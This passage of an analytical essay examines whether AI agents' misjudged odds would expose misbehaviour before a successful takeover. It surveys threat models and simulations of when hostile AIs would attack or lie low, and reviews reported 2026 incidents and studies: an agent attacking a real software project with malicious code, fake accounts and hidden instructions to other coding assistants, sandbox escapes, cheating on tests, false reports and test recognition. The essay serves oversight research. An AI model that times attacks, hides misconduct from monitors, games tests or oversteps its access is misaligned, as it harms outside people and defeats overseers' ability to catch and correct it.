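| None | Year 3 | 30% |
| 5 points | Year 6 | 60% |
| 10 points | Year 8 | 80% |

In the last case, overconfidence falls as fast as the true chance of success rises, so the agent's estimate stays at 50% for five years and is accurate by the time it starts to rise. This agent never makes a premature attempt, even though it was badly overconfident for years. The outcome depends on whether self-judgment improves as fast as the ability to do harm, which a single measurement of today's overconfidence can't show.

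### Failures by agents that judge well

An agent that acts only when its true chance of success is 80% still fails one time in five. Over five independent attempts, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.8^5, or 67%. To keep that chance below 5%, the agent would need a 99% chance of success on each attempt. With 100 attempts, it would need 99.95% on each. Accurate self-judgment therefore removes visible failures only if the agent rarely acts or waits until it is almost certain.

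Opportunities to take over a company may be rare, but opportunities to steal, sabotage or lie are more common. Suppose an agent has 100 such opportunities, with true chances of success spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and its threshold is again 80%.

| How the agent judges its chances | Attempts | Failures |
|---|---|---|
| Knows every true chance | 20 | 2 |
| Overrates every chance by 30 points | 50 | 12.5 |
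| Always estimates 50% | 0 | 0 |
| Always estimates 85% | 100 | 50 |

The agent that always estimates a 50% chance of success is calibrated but can't tell good opportunities from bad ones. It never acts, so nobody sees it fail. An agent can therefore stop acting just by learning that it usually fails, which is much easier than learning to recognize the attempts that would work. The period when clumsy misbehavior is visible could shrink well before agents get good at recognizing those attempts. Once they did, they would start acting again, with few failures.

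When an overconfident agent tries to score deliberately low on a test, Barkan and colleagues expect it to miss its target score noticeably. Better calibration would remove that warning sign too.

### Would the first takeover attempt succeed?

Soon after GPT-3 appeared in 2020, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that a warning shot for deception was unlikely. By a warning shot he meant obvious harm in the real world, so catching a deceptive model in a laboratory would not count. He expected advanced AIs to be trained in much the same way and so, if they were misaligned, to have much the same goals. If developers missed the deception during training, the AIs could wait and then turn on people together when people could no longer recover.

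Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher known for his forecasts of AI progress, interpreted this argument in a way that does not require a sudden jump in ability. He distinguished between the ability to take over the world, the ability to deceive people, and the ability to know whether a takeover would currently succeed. All three could improve gradually. But if deception and self-judgment mature first, he argued, AIs will not try to take over until they are likely to succeed, so their first attempt will probably work. He compared this to a mutiny. Sailors who want to overthrow their captain keep quiet until enough of the crew is on their side, so the captain may never see a failed attempt, even though support for the mutiny grew steadily.

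Kokotajlo therefore rejected the sordid stumble, at least for attempts to take over the world. His argument depends on the order in which the skills arrive, which current evidence gives some reason to doubt. Models that can settle open problems in mathematics still greatly overestimate how many they will settle. But an AI might judge its chances of a takeover better than its chances of proving a theorem, if only because it can see that a takeover is unlikely to succeed.

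Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that people deceive one another all the time without waiting until they can take over the world, and that we should expect AIs to do the same. He thought an absence of warning shots would most likely mean that AIs' abilities had jumped suddenly. He then gave odds for several kinds of warning, assuming that abilities improve without sudden jumps and that people have not solved the problem by the time AIs that could deliberately do each kind of damage are doing a significant amount of work.

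| Severity | One of Shah's examples | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| Minor damage, mostly lost trust | A cleaning robot sweeps dust under the rug, knowing the user would disapprove | 95% |
| Comparable to a crime | An AI in charge of a company embezzles money | 90% |
| Major damage and huge news | An AI blows up an "enemy building" after hiding its plans | 60% |
| A failed attempt to take over the world | An AI tries to overthrow the major governments at once | 20% |

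Shah said the 20% mostly reflected a reluctance to rule anything out, so he and Kokotajlo disagreed little about failed takeovers. They disagreed more about smaller warnings, which Kokotajlo thought would make institutions only moderately more careful. Shah expected a major increase in caution if people weren't already being very careful. Better self-judgment could therefore remove the most dramatic warnings but leave many smaller ones, whose value would depend on how people responded.

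Kokotajlo also questioned whether a patient AI would commit smaller crimes. If it tricked a chief executive into handing over the company's money, the executive would probably find out and shut it down, ending any chance of a later takeover. Under the earlier formula for the action threshold, L / (G + L), the answer depends on how likely a later takeover is. Suppose the theft is worth 1 to the AI and a takeover is worth 100. If the AI has a 50% chance of taking over later, it stands to lose 50 if exposed, so it should steal only if it is at least 98% sure of getting away with it. If its chance of a later takeover is 1%, it stands to lose 1, and the threshold falls to 50%.

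Small crimes are therefore more likely from AIs that do not expect to take over. Overconfidence can make an AI more cautious about small crimes, because an AI that overrates its future thinks it has more to lose. Kokotajlo's argument applies best to ambitious AIs with good prospects, and Shah's to the many weaker AIs that would probably come before them.

### The most overconfident AI may act first

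In his 2023 post on whether an AI might wrongly expect to conquer the world, McCluskey assumed that there would be several leading AIs, that they would differ in how well they judged their own abilities, and that progress would be at most about five times as fast as over the previous decade. He concluded that some AI would mistakenly believe it could take over before any AI really could, and that it would try if its goals were bad enough.

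McCluskey compared this AI to a child with an IQ of 200 and unusual access to resources. It would be good at tasks where it could learn from feedback, such as influencing public opinion, but worse at fighting a war, which it could not practice. He put the chance of something like this at more than 10%, given his assumptions. He imagined outcomes ranging from a century of lost progress to a lifeless Earth, so the failure would not necessarily be a mild warning.

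A writer on AI risk who uses the name titotal made a similar argument with simulations. In the simplest one, 1,000 hostile AIs each guess how many years they must prepare to have, say, an 80% chance of defeating humanity. The right answer is ten years, and the guesses are correct on average, with a standard deviation of two years. Each AI attacks after the number of years it guessed. The first attack most often came after about 3.8 years with 1,000 AIs, and after about 7.5 years with ten.

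The table gives the results that follow from the same assumptions by calculation.

| Number of AIs | Average time of first attack | Chance that nobody attacks early |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3.5 years | Practically zero |
| 10 | 6.9 years | 0.1% |
| 3 | 8.3 years | 12.5% |

With three AIs, titotal found a decent chance that the first attack would come on time and an equal chance that it would come at least four years early. Under the stated assumptions, the chance of it coming at least four years early is lower, at about 7%.

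This is the optimizer's curse again, applied to AIs instead of plans. It can affect the earlier model even if no AI is biased. Suppose each AI's estimate of its chances is right on average but has a fixed random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, and each AI acts once its estimate reaches a threshold of 80%. A single AI first acts, on average, when its true chance is 80%. The first attempt comes at a true chance of about 72% with three AIs, 65% with ten, and 48% with 1,000. A thousand AIs that are right on average would therefore make their first attempt at about the same true chance as one AI that is overconfident by 30 points.

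In another simulation, titotal released the AIs over five years, with later ones needing less time to prepare and making smaller errors of judgment. The first attack typically came after 1.7 years and was 7.6 years premature, because the early AIs had a head start and the worst judgment. But when titotal spread the releases over 50 years and assumed the first AIs needed 100 years to prepare, the first attack was well prepared. Even the overconfident early AIs planned to wait so long that later, better ones overtook them. Cutting the first AIs' preparation time to 70 years made the first attack premature again.

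In these simulations, each AI guesses once and never checks its progress. A real AI that expected to be ready in three years could reassess its position in the third year and decide to wait longer. That would prevent many of the earliest attacks. But agents don't always correct themselves, as shown by the Claude models that grew more overconfident during software repairs. The simulations also assume that every AI is hostile. If only one in a hundred were, a population of 1,000 would contain ten possible attackers.

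An AI that is bad at judging its chances is probably also bad at attacking. titotal acknowledges that such an AI's failed attack might be laughable and make people feel safer than they are. A series of increasingly serious failures would be harder to dismiss, but it would require many hostile AIs acting at different times.

### How many AIs judge independently?

Companies can run a thousand copies of one model, but those copies share training and will tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose again that each copy's error has a standard deviation of 10 points, but that any two copies' errors have a correlation of 0.9. The largest error among 1,000 copies will then average about 10 points, roughly the same as for four independent AIs, whereas it would average 32 points for 1,000 independent AIs.

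Most of the error in this example is shared by all the copies. If it makes the model too cautious, nearly all of them will wait. If it makes the model overconfident, many may act at about the same time, which could be harder to stop than one copy acting alone. The copies' errors would still differ somewhat, because each copy gets different instructions and sees different information.

Hubinger and Shah disagreed about how alike advanced AIs would be. Hubinger expected developers to copy successful systems and reuse the same training process, and he thought further training for particular tasks would mostly preserve existing goals. Shah expected this further training to make AIs differ more, because companies would adapt them to very different work. Models from different developers can still all overrate their chances, as the three that Kaddour and colleagues tested did. This would make all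 their attempts earlier, but it would not make them act at different times.

Only a few companies build the most capable models, so titotal's simulations with three or ten AIs are probably more realistic than the one with 1,000. With so few AIs, the most overconfident one would still tend to act early, but in the simple model this lowers the first attempt's true chance of success by only 8 to 15 points. The effect would be larger if the AIs' errors varied more.

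### Pressure to act before replacement

Lying low makes sense only if an agent expects to have a better opportunity later. It may not, because developers could replace it with a new model or change its goals through further training. Suppose success is worth 1 to the agent, while failure and replacement are both worth 0. Its true chance, p, again rises by 10 points a year, and s is the probability that it survives another year with its goals intact. Acting now is worth p, and waiting a year is worth s(p + 0.1), so the agent should act once

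p > 0.1s / (1 − s).

| Yearly risk of replacement or changed goals | True chance at which the agent acts |
|---|---|
| 5% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% |
| 20% | 40% |
| 30% | 23% |
| 50% | 10% |

This agent judges its chances perfectly, but if it faces a 20% yearly risk of replacement, it acts when its chance of success is 40%, so it fails more often than it succeeds. This kind of pressure could keep misbehavior visible even if capability training made agents fully calibrated.

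*Wouldn't weak AI agents provide warning?*, a question posted online, uses similar reasoning. An AI near human level would probably fail if it tried to destroy humanity. But people might discard it after testing, and its successors would be unlikely to share its peculiar goals, so an attempt could be worthwhile despite the poor odds if it valued success enough. According to the post, such attempts would provide a warning unless AI develops so quickly that it skips from well below human ability to well above it.

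The essay *Can the AI afford to wait?* focuses on how training could change an AI's goals while the AI was still preparing for a takeover attempt. The AI might accept the change in return for greater ability if the new goals were similar to the old ones, but if they were very different, waiting would be almost as bad as losing. The essay suggests that the AI would compare how fast its goals were changing with how fast its chances were improving. It concludes that the first takeover attempt might be weaker and easier to defeat than people expect.

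Readers of the essay disagreed about whether such an AI would reason this carefully. One expected some early AIs to act too soon and others to wait too long, because their training may not have taught them to make this choice well. Another replied that an AI with more than about a 5% chance of permanently disempowering humanity would probably be quite rational. A third pointed out that an AI too weak to take over has other options, such as trading with people, arguing openly for its goals or seeking legal rights. Some of these would reveal that its goals differ from people's, even without a failed attack.

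An AI that fears replacement may still not attempt a takeover if it hopes its successors will succeed at one. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* describes a fictional AI in March 2028 that is misaligned but realistic about its weakness. It mostly does its work, occasionally sabotages safety research, and never attempts a takeover. Because it judges its chances accurately, nobody discovers its misalignment, and people don't get the warning they needed. The company deploys a more capable misaligned model in December, and that deployment eventually leads to a takeover.

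Redwood Research does not assume that the successor would share the earlier AI's goals. An AI that cares about its own survival or welfare may care little about a different AI's victory. Two misaligned AIs could also end up with different goals by chance, and developers could make this more likely by changing the training data between models. By the table's logic, changing the data would give an early AI more reason to act before it was replaced. That might lengthen the visible period, but only by provoking more attempts, some of which could succeed.

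The proposed alternative is to offer early AIs a deal. A company would pay an AI to reveal its misalignment and stop its sabotage, for instance by donating to a foundation that serves the AI's interests. An AI that knows it has almost no chance of taking over has good reason to accept, while an overconfident one might refuse. Better self-judgment could replace some accidental warnings with voluntary ones. But the AI would have to trust people to keep their promise, which Redwood Research considers the main obstacle.

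Developers already replace their leading models often, and those models have not responded with frequent takeover attempts. They may have no goals that call for a takeover, see no chance of success, or not think of replacement as a reason to attempt one.

### Misbehavior that involves no weighing of odds

The threshold model applies only to agents that consider their chances before they misbehave. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, tested seven models in a situation that tempted them to cheat. Each model worked on 20 small programming tasks. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification, so an agent that followed the specification could not pass them all. An agent cheated if it edited the tests or changed its program to satisfy the contradictory test.

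Two Claude models never cheated, while the other five cheated in 65% to 100% of their runs. In 97% of the 467 cheating runs, the agent's reasoning showed that it had recognized the contradiction, but only 35% included reasoning about whether a grader, reviewer or auditor would notice. If better self-judgment had prevented all of that 35%, about two thirds of the cheating would have remained. The true share may be higher than 35%, because two of the models showed only summaries of their reasoning and an agent might consider its chances of being caught without writing anything down.

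The agents' behavior also suggests that many were not weighing the odds of getting caught. In half of the runs, the instructions warned that a human auditor would review every change to the files. An agent worried about getting caught should have cheated much less after this warning. Kimi K3's cheating rate fell from 95% to 43%, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 97% to 75%. The warning made little or no difference to the other three models that cheated.

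Threatening the agents with shutdown did not make them cheat more. Among GPT-5.6 Sol, Qwen3.7-Plus and DeepSeek V4 Pro, the cheating rate was 68% without pressure and 67% under the threat, but it rose to 86% when the instructions described repeated failure and criticism. The shutdown result does not support the idea that fear of replacement lowers agents' thresholds for misbehaving, although cheating on a programming test is very different from attempting a takeover. Ozer and Nti did not plan these comparisons in advance, so the results are only suggestive.

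Some models respond to the odds of punishment. In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) had twelve models recommend a supplier for a company's printer cartridges. An environmental regulation covered the purchase, and the cheapest certified supplier charged $2,400 more than the cheapest uncertified one. The researchers varied the wording of the rule, the size of the fine and the likelihood of an audit.

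A company that cared only about money would break the rule whenever the expected fine was less than $2,400. If the fine was $2,400, it would break the rule unless an audit was certain, and if the fine was $7,200, it would do so only if the chance of an audit was below one third. Gemini 3 Flash behaved partly like such a company. When the rule said that certification was required, the model complied in 34% of trials with the smaller fine and an "unlikely" audit, and in every trial with the larger fine and a "likely" audit.

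Yet Gemini also always complied when the instructions mentioned no fine. A pure cost calculation can't explain that, because adding even a small penalty should make breaking the rule less attractive. Mentioning the fine may have led Gemini to treat a firm rule as one it could pay to break. GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen 3.5 Flash always complied, with or without the small fine. A threshold based on expected gains and losses poorly describes how models like these behave.

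Other pressures lowered compliance without changing the odds of an audit. When the regulation was loosely worded and weakly enforced, a user with an urgent deadline brought every model's compliance down to 9% or less. The models were also mostly open about breaking the rule, mentioning the regulation in their stated reasoning in 96% of 6,743 violations. An agent that openly explains why it is ignoring a rule is not counting on going unnoticed, so a more accurate estimate of its chances of being caught would not stop it.

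A clearer instruction can sometimes remove the cause of misbehavior, which better self-judgment would not do. When Ozer and Nti told their agents to follow the specification if a test contradicted it, and to report the conflict, none of the seven models cheated in 280 runs. If visible misbehavior became rarer, people would need to find out whether developers had removed its cause or agents had learned to wait until they were more likely to succeed.

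## What the misbehavior seen in 2026 can and cannot tell us

In 2026, developers and evaluators caught AI agents attacking real computer systems, submitting false information and cheating on tasks. In several tests, newer models misbehaved in these ways much less often. If poor self-judgment explains the visible cases, the agents must have weighed their chances of succeeding or going unnoticed and got them wrong. But an agent might act without weighing its chances, or see nothing wrong with the act and so have no reason to hide it.

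### An attack on a real software project

On July 28, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in a hacking test had taken sustained action against real people and organizations. Staff contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it.

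The agents were supposed to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. AISI ran this challenge 122 times with several models, and in ten runs an agent took unsanctioned action on the live internet. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that nine of those ten were among Claude Mythos 5's 43 runs. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and Mythos 5 ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models.

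In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project. It submitted the code, created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused the code, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026) concludes that the attempt did no real-world harm.

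The attack failed and people noticed it, but that does not show the agent misjudged its chances. Mythos 5 had called the people it targeted "personas", as if they were characters in the exercise. In August, UK AISI could not yet tell when the agent had understood that it was acting in the real world.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this belief mattered by restarting the task from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers edited this summary to include up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. A simulator supplied the results of every tool call, so nothing reached the internet.

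With about four edits, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But it continued the attack in 25 of 25 replays even with all 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25.

So the attack did not depend on an honest mistake about the maintainer. The replays provide less evidence about self-judgment, because the edits changed what the agent knew about its victim but did not change its chances of success. A test of self-judgment would have involved telling the agent that the maintainer rejected most outside contributions, or that AISI was watching its network traffic.

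Järviniemi and colleagues also listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, all of which favored the conclusion that let the agent carry on. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited a settings file for an AI coding assistant as evidence, although many human programmers keep one. In 17%, it argued that a proper exercise would never authorize an attack on an outsider, so the maintainer could not be an outsider, but this assumes the attack was authorized.

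The researchers call this motivated reasoning. They suspect that training favored models whose reasoning reached whatever conclusion let them complete the task, but they had no access to the training and describe their evidence as indirect. If they are right, the same pressure could also inflate success estimates, since an agent can continue more easily if it believes its plan will work, just as it can if it believes it has permission. The researchers did not ask the models for success estimates, so this is a guess.

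### What stopped the agents that held back

Järviniemi and colleagues then tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges, each of which tempted the agent to attack an outsider. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code and, when it did not, the main explanation in its reasoning.

| Model | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
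| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

GPT-5.5 and Opus 5.5 both have perfect scores, but Opus 5.5 mostly reasoned that an attack would be wrong, while GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it would not work. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up after it failed to get an email account and could not pass the check against automated sign-ups on GitHub, which hosts the project.

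Agents that stop at practical barriers are already judging, at least roughly, whether they can carry out an attack. Lying low also requires judging whether anyone will notice. As such agents become more skilled, they will face fewer barriers and may attack more often. Järviniemi and colleagues think this could partly explain why attack rates rose from Opus 4.8 to Mythos 5 and from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6 Astra. For these models, greater capability seems to have made misbehavior more visible.

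Two of the figures need caution. Opus 4.8 ran out of room for its reasoning in 153 of 200 runs, so it might have attacked more in longer tests. GPT-6 Astra wrote in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated, and it might have behaved better if it had believed its victims were real.

### Incidents that people found late

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four more cases in which Claude models broke into real systems during hacking tests. The instructions said that Claude was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. These agents therefore had a better excuse than Mythos 5 had in AISI's test. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) blames poor operational security, but also motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm for the sake of a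 narrow task.

One of the four incidents happened in January, but Anthropic didn't discover it until August. The company's first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts, had missed it. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, and found no other case as serious.

Anthropic described milder cases in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around tokens or fees that restricted access to data, used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web tool, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic considers the real-world impact minimal.

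In July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website, as Fortune and The Business Times reported in October. The police system marked the tip as spam. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Nothing in these accounts suggests that Claude weighed its chances of getting caught and misjudged them. An agent that works around a fee has noticed the restriction, but may treat it as one more technical obstacle. The false tip may have involved even less thought, if the agent was filling in a form without considering who would read it.

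The delays show that clumsy misbehavior can stay hidden without any skill from the agent. People found it when they searched the right records, two months later in one case and about seven months later in another. Järviniemi and colleagues add that Anthropic's after-the-fact monitoring would probably have missed one of the hacking incidents, because the model's bad reasoning made the attack sound acceptable. Motivated reasoning could therefore shorten the period when misbehavior is visible, even if agents never learned to judge their chances.

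*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluator METR, includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled a user even on closer review. Somewhat reassuringly, no agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. But this result is partly inevitable, because people can collect only the incidents they find. If agents had committed 100 such acts and hidden ten perfectly, the collection would contain at most 90, all of them detectable.

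### Cheating on ordinary tasks

Rates from repeated tests avoid some of this problem, because researchers set up every opportunity to misbehave and can count the agents that decline it. In December 2026, the safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks across 25 scenarios. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), Faisal describes an agent that had to free up space in a shared storage area. It deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report.

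According to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 each in 4.1%, and Grok 4.7 in 50.9%. Google's models ranged from 8.0% for Gemini 4 Neon to 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, with Gemini 4 Hydrogen at 18.6%.

We cannot tell from these rates why one model cheats less than another. An agent that rarely cheats may care about doing the job properly, or it may be better at guessing what a grader will notice. A low rate in one kind of test also does not guarantee a low rate in another. For example, GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, but it was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave known obstacles out of its reports.

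UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes cheating in all of the institute's capability tests. CyberScoop reports that a model's tendency to cheat was unrelated to its capability, and that when users challenged models about breaking the rules, fewer than half of the replies called it "wrong". If capability improved self-judgment, and better self-judgment prevented cheating, the more capable models should have cheated less. The replies suggest that many agents did not see the cheating as wrong, though they could also have been defending themselves.

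Warnings reduce cheating, but not always for the expected reason. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking challenges. Without any warning, the models passed 41.5% of the challenges but solved only 26.1% honestly, because 37.1% of their passes involved cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behavior and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

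The agents may have cheated less because they weighed the penalty, or because the list showed them what counted as cheating. The remaining cheating shifted from searching the web toward probing the test's infrastructure, and in four models a warning made cheating more common. A follow-up could give some agents the list without the threat and others the threat without the list. If the threat alone reduced cheating, and reduced it more when agents had reason to expect an audit, that would be good evidence that they were weighing their chances.

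### Steady goals or inconsistent failures

So far these cases concern single acts, but an agent that wants to lie low must behave well every time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied how consistent models' failures are. They divided error into two parts:

Error = bias² + variance.

Bias is the error that remains after averaging over many attempts, and variance measures how much the attempts differ. If the right answer is 10, a model that always answers 14 has a squared bias of 16 and no variance. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias and a variance of 16. Both have the same total error, but only the first fails in a consistent direction. The researchers call the share of error that comes from variance "incoherence", so the first model scores 0 and the second scores 1.

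Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Qwen3 on exam questions, software repairs and safety questions. The longer the models reasoned or the more actions they took, the more of their error came from variance. Larger models were more consistent in their errors on easy tasks, but on hard tasks they were no more consistent and sometimes less so. The researchers conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended.

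Even an agent with excellent self-judgment could still visibly misbehave if its decisions are inconsistent. Suppose an agent faces 100 tempting opportunities to misbehave, would do best to decline them all, and has a 98% chance of declining each one. Its chance of declining all 100 is 0.98^100, or 13%. If it instead considered each decision three times and followed the majority, that chance would rise to 89%, provided the three judgments were independent. Hägele and colleagues found that combining several answers did reduce inconsistency.

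The study is a limited guide to misbehavior because its models date from the summer of 2025 and its method needs a known right answer, so it cannot measure hidden goals. Mythos 5's attack also fits neither description neatly, since an agent can be unpredictable about whether it starts to misbehave but very persistent once it has started. The model took unsanctioned action in only nine of 43 runs, which looks inconsistent. But once the attack was under way, the model continued in all 25 replays despite strong evidence against it, and its bad arguments all supported the same conclusion.

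### Three explanations for falling rates

Some rates of misbehavior have fallen sharply. Anthropic placed models in a sandbox, a closed environment, with deliberate gaps and tested whether they would use credentials or files from outside it. Mythos 5 did so in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026). In AISI's simulated challenges, the rate fell from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1.

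Newer models may have better values, so that they see such acts as wrong and avoid them whether or not anyone is watching. They may instead be better at judging what people would catch, or they may recognize tests and behave well in them. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of tests explains the improvement since Mythos 5.

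The models' stated reasons support better values as the explanation. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 mostly said they declined to attack because it was harmful or out of scope, while Mythos 5 mostly cited practical barriers. But a model might also cite harm or scope if it suspected that its alignment was being tested. UK AISI found in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee, which makes their stated reasons less reliable evidence.

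Models may recognize tests often enough to explain the whole fall in misbehavior from 39% to 3.1%. In one UK AISI test, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. Suppose a model misbehaved as often as Mythos 5 when it suspected nothing, and never when it suspected a test. It would need to suspect a test in 92% of scenarios to produce that fall. In real work, where it had less reason to suspect a test, it would misbehave almost as often as Mythos 5.

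That calculation shows only that the explanation is possible. A model can consider that a situation might be a test without behaving well because of it, and the 96% comes from a different test than the sandbox rates. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models, yet Opus 5.5 had nearly the same sandbox rate as Mythos 5.2. This is slight evidence that recognizing tests was not the main cause, unless Opus 5.5 was already suspicious enough to behave well almost every time.

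Recognizing a test can also raise the rate of misbehavior. An agent may be more likely to attack victims it treats as imaginary, but less likely to misbehave if it treats the task as a test of its values. In AISI's simulated challenges, Mythos 5 mentioned a possible alignment evaluation in only 2% of runs, and newer Claude models did so much more often. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore say they cannot confidently attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment.

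There is less direct evidence that agents have become better at judging what people would catch. None of these studies asked agents to estimate the probability that someone would notice, or compared such estimates with what happened. If better judgment explained a drop in misbehavior, the drop should occur mainly where detection is likely. Suppose an older model misbehaves in 30% of scenarios, both where detection is likely and where it is unlikely. A newer model that is better at judging detection might misbehave in 0% of the first group and still in 30% of the second, while one with better values might misbehave in 15% of both. With equal numbers of each scenario, both newer models would average 15%, so publishing only the average would hide the difference.

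| What researchers could do | Better values | Better judgment of getting caught | Recognition of tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make misbehavior harder to detect | Rate stays low | Rate rises | Rate stays low if the task still looks like a test |
| Make the test look like ordinary work | Rate stays low | Rate stays low if monitoring is just as obvious | Rate rises |
| Search records of real work | Little misbehavior of any kind | Few clumsy attempts, perhaps some well-hidden ones | More misbehavior than tests suggest |

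These explanations can overlap. An agent may behave well in a test because it expects researchers to read everything it does there. Recognizing the test is then part of judging what people would catch. Researchers would therefore need to vary the chance of detection and the realism of the task separately, using the same model.

It is hard to make a test realistic enough that a model won't suspect it is being tested. Researchers could instead try to lower that suspicion directly by changing the model's activations, much as Kumaran, Daw and colleagues changed Gemma's confidence. If misbehavior then rose sharply, recognizing the test was likely one reason the model had behaved better before, provided that the change had not also weakened its caution or its understanding of the task.
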